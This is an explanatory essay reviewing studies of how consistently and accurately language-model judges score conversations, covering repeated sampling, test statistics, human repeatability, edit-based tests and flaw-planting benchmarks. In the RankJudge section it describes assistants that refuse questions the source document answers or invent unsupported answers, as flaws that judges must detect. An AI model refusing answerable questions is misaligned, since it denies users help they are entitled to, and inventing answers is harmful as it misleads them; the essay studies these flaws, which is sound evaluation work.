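At temperature zero, a judge that reasons before it answers can even give a verdict that it would usually reject when sampled. Suppose a judge starts with the cost objection in 55% of sampled runs and then names Ana as the winner in 60% of those. In the other 45%, it starts with the objection about phones, which Ana ignored, and then names Ben in 90% of those. Overall, it names Ben 62.5% of the time. But at temperature zero it always starts with the cost objection, because that is the likelier first step, and then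 names Ana, because that is the likelier verdict after it.

This may be why majority votes improved accuracy in *Rating Roulette* but setting the temperature to zero did not. A vote combines several lines of reasoning, while a run at temperature zero follows only one. Voting helps only if the judge is right more often than wrong, because it favors the judge's usual verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. If each run has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority of three is right 65% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

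Running a judge several times at a moderate temperature is therefore more informative than running it once at zero. If five runs split 3 to 2 over whether Ana addressed the objections, a researcher would learn that the case is close for the judge, as it might be for a careful human reader.

### When a reliability figure describes the test material

Some researchers have tried to avoid repeated runs by using statistics that exam boards developed to assess a test from a single sitting. One of these is KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937 for tests marked right or wrong. It is high when people who get one item right also tend to get the others right:

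KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of people who get item j right, and s² is the variance of their total scores. To apply the formula to a judge model, researchers replace the people with the texts the model scores and the items with the points on a checklist.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why we can learn little about the judge from the result. Suppose a perfect judge marks debate speeches on ten points, such as whether the speaker gives a reason or answers an objection, and each speech has an even chance of meeting any point. If the points are independent of each other, the total scores have a variance of 2.5. The sum in the formula is also 2.5, so KR-20 is 0. If half of the speeches meet all ten points and the rest meet none, the variance is 25 and the same perfect judge gets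 a KR-20 of 1.

Zhu tested this with 210 short answers to science questions, built so that the correct mark for every checklist point was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked them, and 180 of its replies were usable. It got 4.72% of the marks wrong, nearly always by giving credit for something the answer lacked. For example, it gave credit for an expansion valve that an answer about refrigerators never mentioned. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A model that made no errors would therefore have had almost the same KR-20, so the 0.52 does not measure the model's reliability.

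The match was partly a coincidence. Random mistakes at the same rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but Haiku's mistakes tended to cluster in the same answers, which raised it. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied in quality. A judge that was wrong 20% of the time could have the same KR-20 as one that was wrong 10% of the time, if the answers it scored varied more.

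Zhu recommends also calculating any such figure on the correct marks, to see what a perfect judge would get. Where no correct marks exist, researchers can reword the instruction and measure how much the scores change. Repeating one fixed prompt measures only the randomness in producing an answer, not the effect of the wording. Anyone who uses a judge in practice chooses one wording, and the scores depend on that choice.

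Alpha also depends on how much the scored texts vary, because that variation determines how much disagreement to expect by chance. This could partly explain the very low figures for fluency in *Rating Roulette*. If nearly all the summaries were fluent, even a few one-point changes would be large compared with the differences between summaries.

### How repeatable are people?

A judge model's inconsistency counts against it only if people are more consistent. Researchers in essay grading, physical therapy and medical diagnosis routinely ask the same person to rate the same thing twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that the benchmarks used to test judge models lack these repeat ratings, and cite two 2023 papers by Abercrombie and colleagues on how rarely language researchers collect them.

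A typical rater should match her own earlier scores at least as well as she matches another person's, so agreement between people gives a rough lower limit on how consistently one person scores. Tiwari's raters correlated at 0.967 with each other and would presumably have repeated their own scores almost perfectly. On the MT-Bench conversations, Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an alpha of 0.478 between people, so a person's alpha with herself was probably at least about that high. Qwen3's alpha with itself was 0.563, which could be better or worse than a typical person's.

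The true human figure could be much higher than the limit, because people can disagree with one another even when each is perfectly consistent. One rater might always say that Ana failed to address all the objections because she ignored the one about phones, while another might always say that she succeeded because he doesn't consider the phone remark a serious objection.

Dentella and colleagues found that people can be very consistent when answering short comprehension questions with clear answers. It is harder to guess whether people would be as consistent when awarding points for arguments, because they would have to weigh several things at once and turn the result into a number.

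Memory also complicates the comparison. A person who rates a debate twice in one afternoon may remember the first score and repeat it, while a judge model normally starts each request with no record of the last one. Waiting a few weeks between ratings would reduce the problem, but some raters might change their minds in that time about what makes an argument good.

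## Does inconsistent scoring show that a model did not understand?

When Ben says "Fine, so it's not the money", he drops the cost objection. A reader who followed the exchange will answer yes every time they are asked whether he dropped it, because the transcript stays the same. If a judge model answers yes on one run and no on the next, something other than the transcript must be affecting its answer. This is the best reason to treat inconsistency as a sign of poor understanding, and it is strongest for questions with one clear answer.

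### Simple questions, asked three times

Dentella and colleagues put comprehension questions of this kind to seven models and 400 people. The 40 short items were about who did what to whom, with common verbs and no pronouns or negation. The right answer was yes for half of them and no for the rest. In December 2023 and February 2024, each model answered every item three times with no limit on length and three times when asked for a one-word answer. Each person answered 20 items three times. The abstract gives a total of 26,680 answers, but the numbers in the methods section add up to 25,680.

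GPT-4 did best, with 83% of its answers correct. Falcon and Llama 2 each got 66%, and Google's Bard did worse than chance. Bard was also the least stable, giving the same answer all three times on 66% of items, compared with 83% for Falcon, the most stable.

Dentella and colleagues considered that a model might answer fluently because it works out from the sentences who did what, or because it exploits patterns in its training text that often go with the right answer. A model that works out who did what should answer correctly every time, since the sentences don't change. People make mistakes too, but Dentella and colleagues attributed these to factors such as distraction and limited memory, which a person can overcome by thinking again. They saw no comparable excuse for the models' mistakes. Some of these were also very odd. When told that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, Gemini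 replied that it couldn't tell whether Franck had been read to without knowing details such as what John was reading.

The instability was milder than it sounds, though. Bard gave the same answer all three times on 66% of items. A model that gave its preferred answer to each question 87% of the time would be equally consistent, while coin flips would match three times on only 25% of items. Bard therefore strongly favored one answer on most questions, and since fewer than half of its answers were right, it must often have favored the wrong one. Wrong answers are stronger evidence than inconsistency that these models did not understand.

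### The same questions, two years later

The results are now mainly of historical interest. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models, o1-mini and GPT-5, answered all of the same questions correctly. The questions came out in 2024, so they could have been in GPT-5's training data, but GPT-5 is also far from the strongest model available in late 2026.

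Rakshit and colleagues tested 120 people, who did worse than the people in the original study. Those who could look back at the sentences while answering got 85% right, and those who saw the question only after the sentences had disappeared got 73%. GPT-4's 2023 score of 83% is between the two.

One reason for the human errors is that 40% of the items asked about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. For example, if Mary kissed Alice, was Mary kissed? The official answer is no, because the text doesn't say so, but a reader could reasonably guess that Alice kissed her back. People, Bard and Gemini all made more errors on these items. Someone who understood such a question could still hesitate between what the text states and what it suggests, and so might answer differently the next time.

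Rakshit and colleagues also had 350 new participants check the coding of the models' 840 longer replies. The researchers overturned the original coding of a reply only if at least 80% of its checkers disagreed with it. By this standard, 191 replies coded as wrong were right and 54 coded as right were wrong, so the original coding had understated the models' accuracy on these replies by about 16 percentage points. For example, Falcon correctly answered that Molly had laughed at Andrew, but the original coders had marked it wrong.

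Rakshit and colleagues infer from the replies that the models could see earlier questions in the same conversation. A repeated question can then look like a hint that the first answer was wrong. People also saw repeats, but they probably realized that a computer was showing them automatically. Rakshit and colleagues conclude that comparing the stability of people and models is uninformative. That seems too pessimistic, since researchers can avoid this particular problem by starting a new conversation for each repeat.

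For Llama 2, one of the original seven models, Rakshit and colleagues measured whether "Yes" or "No" had the higher probability as the next word after each question, rather than reading the model's replies. The right word had the higher probability on every item. A general preference for "Yes" can't explain this, because half the answers were "No". Llama 2 is also unlikely to have learned the answers from Dentella and colleagues' paper, because it was already in use when they ran their test. The model apparently had the information it needed to answer correctly, even though a third of its written answers were wrong.

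### Having an ability and using it

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how she uses it on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence because she is tired still knows English.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) suggests a similar distinction for models. To test whether a model has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb, one can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is a more probable next word than "is", or one can quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next. Asking also tests whether the model can report what it has learned, which is a separate skill.

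Hu and Levy tested six models, the newest of them versions of GPT-3.5, both by measuring their probabilities directly and by asking them questions. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave better results. The less a question resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less closely the answers matched the probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

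They and others then applied this to *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, a 2023 study by Dentella, Günther and Leivada. It had asked models whether 80 sentences were grammatical and found their answers unstable and biased towards yes. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. The models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in all or nearly all pairs, except for one construction on which people scored only 47%. When Hu and colleagues used the exact prompt people had seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews the dispute and concludes that the original negative results need strong qualification.

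Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that this holds models to a different standard, because people judged one sentence at a time while the models only had to favor one of two. Leivada and colleagues looked for a probability cutoff that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but even the best cutoff sorted only about 60% of them correctly. However, a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, and Hu and colleagues used pairs to remove those influences. A single probability therefore isn't enough to tell whether a sentence is grammatical, but the model may still know something about grammar.

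The gap in consistency between models and people was also narrowing. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, report that GPT-4 judged 80% of sentences correctly, compared with 76% for people. When a sentence was repeated, GPT-4 changed its answer from the previous time in 12.5% of cases, and people did so in 9.6%.

Dentella and colleagues designed their comprehension questions partly to avoid the objection about reporting, since chatbots normally answer questions. Debate scoring doesn't avoid it, because a judge could follow the debate correctly on every run and still switch between saying that Ana had addressed "some" and "all" of the counterarguments.

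If we attributed every failure to performance rather than ability, no test could show that a model lacks an ability. This explanation therefore needs separate evidence that the ability is there, such as Llama 2's probabilities. It also does not help anyone who relies on the scores, because a judge that detected the unanswered objection but gave Ana full marks still gave her the wrong marks.

Hu and Levy also discuss an opposing view from the linguist Roni Katzir, who argued in 2023 that a model's errors directly reflect its competence. Katzir said that more time can help a person recover from misreading a sentence but does not help a language model. That was a fair description of models that answered immediately. Hu and Levy replied that models sometimes correct their errors if they can write out their reasoning first, as many newer models routinely do.

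### Three imaginary judges

Even if a judge's scores directly expressed its interpretation of a debate, inconsistent scores would not always show a lack of understanding. Suppose 60% of people who read the library debate think Ana won and 40% think Ben did. One judge, sampled at a temperature of 1, names Ana on 60% of its runs and Ben on 40%. As before, three of its runs would all agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). If the judge also matches readers on other debates, naming Ana 90% of the time when 90% of readers favor her, the split in its verdicts exactly matches the split in readers' opinions. Three readers picked at random would also all agree on the library debate only 28% of the time, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they hadn't understood it.

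If 60% of readers say Ana won a debate, a judge that names her every time will match a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. A judge that names her in 60% of its runs will match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so it would look worse on most tests. But the first judge's verdicts, like those of a judge at temperature zero, would not show how close the debate was. To find out whether a judge's varying verdicts track opinion or are merely erratic, researchers would have to run it many times on many debates and compare how often it names each side with the share of people who do.

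Suppose the debate goes on and Ana makes six fair arguments for Sunday opening, such as that students need a quiet place to study and that the building is heated anyway. Ben makes only two arguments, that the lease forbids opening on Sundays and that the landlord has refused to change it, but they are decisive. A judge gives each of Ana's arguments 1 point and each of Ben's 2, the maximum. Ana leads 6 to 4, but the judge names Ben the winner.

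De Wynter and Yuan would have counted this as a mismatch, but the judge hasn't contradicted itself, because it never accepted that the side with more points wins. Without that rule, a reader can think that several decent reasons for opening on Sundays don't outweigh the fact that the library isn't allowed to. The scale also makes the mismatch hard to avoid, because a judge that considers the lease worth ten of Ana's arguments can't score it above 2. The annotators' points and verdicts matched in only 73% of debates, and some of the mismatches may have arisen this way.

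A researcher could find out by asking the judge why Ben won. The verdict makes sense if the explanation mentions the lease. If the explanation is that Ben made more arguments, the judge has failed to follow the debate.

The third judge gives every argument a 2 and calls every debate a draw. Like the cook who rates every soup a 7, it can be perfectly consistent without understanding anything.

### Which inconsistencies count

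The judge's varying answers were harmless because the question of who won has no single right answer, but the question of whether Ben dropped the cost objection does. If a judge answers yes on six runs out of ten and no on the other four, either four or six of its answers are wrong, so its accuracy on that question is at most 60%. Researchers can work this out without human labels, which makes repeating factual questions an easy way to find errors.

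How often the answer changes matters too. One different answer in a hundred could come from sampling or from rounding differences when a server is busy. A judge that gives each of two answers half the time on a clear question has either missed the right answer or failed to use it.

A reversal caused by an irrelevant change is worse than random variation for anyone using the judge, because repeating the run won't remove it. Suppose a judge picks Ana as the winner, then picks Ben when Ana is renamed Carla and the arguments stay the same. The name may have affected the verdict, but a single reversal could also be chance, so researchers should first measure how often the verdict changes when nothing else does. If renaming the speakers changes 20% of verdicts and repetition alone changes 5%, most of the reversals are due to the names.

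Other inconsistencies are much weaker evidence of misunderstanding. A judge that gives the same argument 6 out of 10 and later 7 may just lack a clear boundary between the two scores. Picking different winners in a close debate is also weak evidence. If the winner changes only when the instructions ask for the "more persuasive" speaker instead of the "better" one, the judge may have answered two different questions correctly.

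Contradictions within a single answer deserve more attention than contradictions between runs. Separate runs normally have no memory of each other, so two conflicting runs are a little like two people who disagree. But when a judge writes that Ana ignored the phone objection and, two lines later, that she answered everything, it could see the first statement when it wrote the second. It has either failed to connect the two or produced a score that doesn't depend on the reasons it gave.

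### How much coherence does a belief require?

Some philosophers have held that coherence is part of having beliefs, which gives the argument from inconsistency a more general basis. If understanding the library debate involves believing things about it, such as that Ben has dropped one objection, then a system too incoherent to have beliefs could not understand it.

Donald Davidson argued that we can interpret other people only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and fit together. A belief also depends on related beliefs for its content. Suppose a man says the library is closed on Sundays, but also says people go in and borrow books every Sunday, and sees nothing odd about this. We would wonder whether he meant "closed" in the usual sense. If most of what he said were like this, we could no longer say what he believed about the library, or whether he believed anything about it.

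In Daniel Dennett's version, we treat something as a believer by working out what it ought to think and do if it were rational, and expecting it to do that. He holds that anything whose behavior we can reliably predict this way has beliefs, and that there is no deeper fact to discover. If a judge's answer about the cost objection changes unpredictably with every rewording, attributing a belief to it doesn't help us predict its answers, so by this standard it has no belief about the objection.

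Neither philosopher required perfect coherence, and both discussed irrational people at length. A judge whose answer is that Ben dropped the objection in 19 of 20 runs is predictable enough for Dennett's purposes. It could also have a stable belief about that objection but none about who won. Their views therefore give us reason to doubt a judge that is incoherent throughout, or a particular answer that keeps changing, but not to conclude that a judge understands nothing because some of its scores conflict.

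People would fail a stricter standard that treated any effect of wording as a failure to understand. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When participants read that a program would save 200 of them for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. Other participants read that 400 people would die under the program, which describes the same outcome, and only 22% preferred it. The participants presumably understood what they read, but the wording still influenced their choice of what to do. It would be much more worrying if the wording had changed their answers about how many people would survive.

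### Right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measure how reliably current models answer questions that people find easy. They wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group follow the same logic but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

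The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

If a model that was right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 tries at a question right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is much higher because the mistakes clustered on particular questions. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was right on 97.8% of single tries and would get 97.5% of questions right four times out of four. It rarely switched between right and wrong answers to the same question, and its mistakes were mostly on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Repeating a question would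 therefore reveal almost no inconsistency in this model, though asking different versions of the question would reveal more.

Some of those versions may have been harder in ways the researchers didn't intend. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and mostly got the other three right. Kelly and colleagues had checked that the logic was the same in all four, but since so many models failed the same one, the seemingly irrelevant change may have made it harder.

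Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they answered at least one question correctly in almost every group. But one success in 16 tries at four different questions is a very easy standard to meet. About half of the shortfall in reliability, averaged across the models, came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. An ability that the model has but uses unreliably better explains the other half, where the answers varied. Of 132 errors in simple text procedures, nearly all by small models, 42 fit this explanation exactly, because the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

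Reasoning for longer also made the models more reliable, contrary to Katzir's claim that extra time doesn't help them. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right on 55% of mathematical and symbolic groups with little reasoning and on 97.5% with a lot. The gain on vision questions was only three percentage points.

It is unclear whether people would do better than 86%. Four people tried one question from each group, once each and without tools, and 91% of their answers were correct. All four were right on 63% of these questions, even though the researchers had removed those that fewer than three people could answer. Nobody asked the same person 16 times. Someone who made mistakes at random on 9% of questions would get 16 in a row right only about one time in five, but someone whose mistakes were always on the same questions would do much better.

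These results are fairly weak evidence of how well models understand conversations. Errors in reading images, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The top nine models were right all 16 times on 83% to 97% of the text-only groups of questions, compared with 64% to 89% of the groups with images. Only three groups, or 12 questions, concerned implied meaning or sarcasm. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so the models would probably be more reliable on ordinary questions.

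However, one type of error, which made up 8% of the wrong answers, could easily occur in a debate. The model answered the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a detail that the researchers had changed, or it accepted a false premise. A judge that did the same with the library debate might assume that Ben was still complaining about money at the end, like most people who begin that way, and it could give that wrong answer on every run.

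## Does the model's verdict change when the conversation changes in a way that matters?

Repeating a question won't expose a judge that always treats Ben as still complaining about money, but changing what Ben says will. If his last turn really did repeat the complaint, the right answer would change, but the judge would give the same answer to both versions.

In such a test, a researcher edits one thing in a conversation and asks the judge the same question again. The verdict should stay the same if the edit changes only the wording, but it should change if the edit alters a reason, a concession or a reply that the question depends on. The table shows one edit of each kind to the library debate.

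| Edit | Question for the judge | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: Ben says "OK, money isn't the problem" instead of "Fine, so it's not the money" | Has Ben dropped the cost objection? | Yes | Yes |
| Concession: Ben says "Volunteers still need a paid supervisor" instead | Has Ben dropped the cost objection? | Yes | No |
| Reason: Ana wants Sunday opening because the library has a good history section | Does her reason support opening on Sundays in particular? | Yes | No |
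| Reply: Ana says that many older people have no smartphone, instead of mentioning volunteers | Has Ana answered the cost objection? | Yes | No |

A judge that always says yes gets five of the eight answers right, but its answer never changes.

Whether an edit matters depends on the question. Ben's remark about a supervisor revives the cost objection but doesn't affect whether Ana gave a reason. The size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate whether it matters, because adding "not" can reverse a claim, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it intact.

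Changing only one thing in a dialogue is hard. If the researcher has Ana talk about smartphones instead of volunteers, Ben's reply, "Fine, so it's not the money," no longer makes sense, so the researcher has to rewrite it too or end the transcript before it.

### Invariance and construct sensitivity

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues define a measure for each half of the test:

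invariance S = share of edits after which the judge keeps its verdict, among edits that leave the right verdict unchanged

construct sensitivity R = share of edits after which the judge changes its verdict, among edits that change the right verdict

An ideal judge scores 1 on both S and R. A judge that gives the same verdict to everything has an S of 1 and an R of 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Averaging S and R would give both useless judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues always report the two scores as a pair.

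Neither S nor R limits the other, because they are measured on different edits. Chen and colleagues prove this with a hypothetical judge that can tell neutral edits from meaningful ones. If it keeps its verdict after a random 90% of the neutral edits and changes it after a random 20% of the meaningful ones, S is 0.9 and R is 0.2. The same construction works for any other pair of values. So even if researchers showed that length, formatting and word order never affect a judge, they would not know whether its verdict changes when an argument gets worse.

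### Seven judges and a set of scientific claims

Chen and colleagues measured S and R on single scientific sentences, not on dialogue. The judge assessed whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim stronger by removing a word like "may" or adding one like "substantially". The neutral edits changed the formatting, the order of the clauses or how formal the sentence was.

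Three people decided which edits mattered. If a language model had decided, the test would have measured whether two models agree. The three people saw both versions of a sentence without knowing which was the original, and said whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. Any two of them gave the same answer about 85% of the time. Models from one family wrote the edits, models from another checked them, and the models acting as judges came from other families.

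Neutral edits were hard to write. When the model lengthened a sentence, it often added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. After Chen and colleagues filtered these out, one of the three annotators still thought that more precise descriptions changed what a sentence claimed, so the researchers dropped all the edits that added length. Length is one of the best-known influences on judge models, so S would probably have been lower with those edits included.

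The judges graded each sentence, and the researchers chose a cutoff to turn the grades into verdicts. Moving the cutoff can raise S and lower R, or the reverse, so they compared the judges at cutoffs where S was at least 0.90. The table also shows R for each kind of edit.

| Judge | S | R | R, wider claims | R, stronger claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
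| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

Across four domains, the judges on average kept their verdict after about 19 in 20 neutral edits but changed it after fewer than one in three meaningful ones. The two judges with the highest invariance (keeping the verdict after neutral edits) had the lowest sensitivity (changing it after meaningful ones), so a test of invariance alone would have ranked them best.

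Every judge missed stronger claims more often than wider ones, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was negligible. The judges did worst when a hedge was removed, changing their verdict only 21% of the time. In a debate, Ana commits herself to more by saying "volunteers will run the desk" than by saying "volunteers could run the desk."

Some of the changed verdicts are probably random. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a sentence a second time, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. But random changes should also appear after neutral edits, and Haiku changed its verdict after only 8% of those, compared with 56% of the meaningful edits. Chance therefore can't explain most of the changes after meaningful edits.

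The average R of 0.319 could understate how sensitive the judges were to the changes. A judge might lower its grade slightly because a claim had become stronger, but not enough to cross the cutoff and change the verdict. R could also overstate their sensitivity, because it counts verdict changes in the wrong direction too. The seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest judges available in late 2026. Chen and colleagues predict that combining several runs or several judges would raise S without raising R, but they haven't tested this.

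### Predicting the labels without following the text

Chen and colleagues suspect that researchers overlooked this problem because relying on surface features can raise a model's score on the standard test sets. They trained simple predictors on five public sets of labels. One predictor used only the length of a response, another used counts of things like punctuation marks and digits, and another used short strings of letters. None was given the question that the response answered.

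In four of the sets, each label marks the better of two responses. The predictors matched between 54.7% and 67.4% of these labels, compared with 50% for guessing. The fifth set contains ratings of individual responses, so it has no comparable figure.

The 67.4% figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-4o matched MT-Bench's majority vote 68% of the time. The two studies may have prepared the votes differently, but 68% agreement is weak evidence that a judge followed the conversations.

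Such shortcuts are hard to remove. RewardBench was designed to prevent judges from succeeding by favoring long responses, but picking the shorter response was still right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, which includes each pair in three styles, came closest to chance at 54.7%.

None of this proves that judge models use length or punctuation. Nor does it prove that the labels are wrong, since good answers may tend to have a certain length, and short strings of letters carry some information about content. Or the people who voted on MT-Bench may simply have preferred answers of a certain length. Chen and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

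### Planting a flaw in a conversation

Another test is to put a known flaw in a conversation and check whether the judge finds it. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023), Google's PaLM 2 detected 62% of replies that the researchers had swapped for random ones and 53% of contradictions, while ChatGPT detected 39% and 10%. For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues damaged 2,400 model-written answers in 22 ways. On average, five judge models missed the drop in quality more than half the time. All of these models are now very old.

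A judge can prefer the better conversation for the wrong reason, so *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tests the judge's reason. Each item has two conversations about the same document, one of which has a flaw in a single turn. The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. If the conversations have three turns, a random guess has a 1 in 42 chance of being right.

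The assistant in the worse conversation does one of seven things:

- It contradicts something it said earlier.
- It evades the question.
- It buries the answer in a muddle.
- It invents an answer that the document doesn't contain.
- It forgets an earlier instruction.
- It guesses what an ambiguous question means instead of asking.
- It refuses to answer a question that the document answers.

In one pair, a user asks whether certain indicators in a machine-learning method are learned. The assistant explains what they do but claims it can't tell from the paper whether training adjusts them, although the paper says it doesn't. The lowest-ranked judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, picked the right conversation and turn but called the flaw evasion rather than unnecessary refusal, so it got no credit. That seems a bit harsh, since the assistant did avoid the question.

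Tang and colleagues tested 21 judges and report the results as Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A judge "plays" against each pair of conversations and wins if it gets full credit:

probability of full credit = 1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

Missed clarifications were the hardest flaws to identify, with a median rating of 1525. Unnecessary refusals and invented answers were the easiest, with a median of 849. The formula implies the following success rates on pairs with these ratings.

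| Judge | Rating | Missed clarification | Unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (highest) | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b (lowest) | 762 | 1% | 38% |

The weakest judge may do worse than guessing on missed clarifications because it rarely chooses that label. Weaker judges were more likely to label any flaw as evasion. In the worst case, a judge chose evasion 41.6 percentage points more often than it actually occurred. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate for each type of flaw was within two points of the true rate. A judge that labels nearly everything as evasion may still detect that something is wrong, but its explanation is little evidence that it can identify the flaw.

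Tang and colleagues don't report how often judges picked the better conversation for the wrong reason, and the ratings don't show it either. In one example from a company's financial report, 17 of the 21 judges picked the better conversation, but only 13 of those also found the right turn. Scoring only the choice of conversation would have given the other four full credit. All 21 judges named the right type of flaw, but the flaw was evasion, so the weaker judges' habit of naming evasion helped them. Even gpt-oss-20b got full credit, while GPT-5.5, the second-best judge overall, picked the wrong conversation.

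Requiring judges to name the flaw made little difference to how they ranked against each other. When they got credit just for identifying the right conversation and turn, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.968 with the original. Judges that were good at finding the flawed turn were generally also good at naming the flaw.

The task was easier than ordinary judging because the judges were told that the worse conversation had exactly one bad reply and were given definitions of all seven types of flaw, whereas a judge scoring a real debate has to work out whether anything went wrong. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, the judges scored one conversation at a time from 1 to 10, without knowing whether it had a flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations more than four points higher on average than the flawed ones, while the gap for the three weakest judges was less than one point.

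GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations in each pair separately, so they differ in their questions and answers as well as in the flaw. Tang and colleagues did this deliberately, because if the flaw were the only difference, a judge could find it by comparing the texts, without assessing either conversation as a whole. But when the texts differ in other ways, a judge might prefer one for a reason unrelated to the flaw. Asking the judge to identify the turn and the type of flaw makes this easier to detect, but grading each version separately, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

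### When a model checks the answers

GPT-5.5 checked the conversations it had written, and 821 of the 1,200 pairs passed. Tang and colleagues then examined 120 of the remaining pairs themselves and found that 17 (14%) had a wrong or ambiguous label. They could see the intended answer and every judge's response while examining the pairs, which may have made them more likely to accept a doubtful label.

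Most of the bad labels were on pairs that the judges found hard, so the researchers removed the hardest 5% of pairs. This probably improved the labels, but it may also have removed some valid conversations that were too hard for the judges. The ranking was almost the same with the removed pairs included.

A test checked by a model can end up containing mainly flaws that models already detect. In Chen and colleagues' study, the model that checked the edits detected only 24% of the wider claims and 9% of the stronger ones. An early version of their procedure kept an edit only if this model classified the edited claim as broader, and the model rejected all 12 of the strengthened claims it assessed. Keeping that rule would have removed the changes that judges tend to miss, and R would have looked much higher.

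*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compares model checks with human labels on edited reviews. Crowdworkers had rewritten the reviews to change what they said about the food or the service, and five other people had labelled the results. Two judge models rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to make the intended change. This raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%, but the judges also rejected half of the correct ones, partly because of awkward wording or other changes in meaning that the human labels didn't cover. Filtering with models can therefore make the labels more accurate while making the test less representative.

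The results can also depend on which model writes the test. When Tang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer, GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd place to 7th and Opus rose from 11th to 3rd. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order. Perhaps a model is better at finding flaws it would have planted itself. If so, part of its score reflects an idea of what the flaw looks like that it shares with the writer.

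Synthetic conversations are also tidier than real ones, where a person might evade a question over several turns or contradict himself in a way that could be a change of mind. Ana's worst mistake is that she never mentions phones, so you can't find it in any single sentence.

### Removing and shuffling earlier turns

Researchers tested dialogue systems with controlled changes to the conversation well before anyone used language models as judges. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) pairs edits that should change a system's reply with edits that should not. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (2019), Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues damaged conversations in ten ways, including removing turns, reordering them and shuffling the words.

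As *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) explains, Sankar and colleagues damaged the conversation history and measured the change in perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a model predicts the text that comes next. If a model uses the history, the damage should make the real next reply harder to predict. In most cases it made little difference. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) similarly reports that models trained on conversations with shuffled turns scored at most 2% lower on average than models trained on the original order. These systems were far simpler than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

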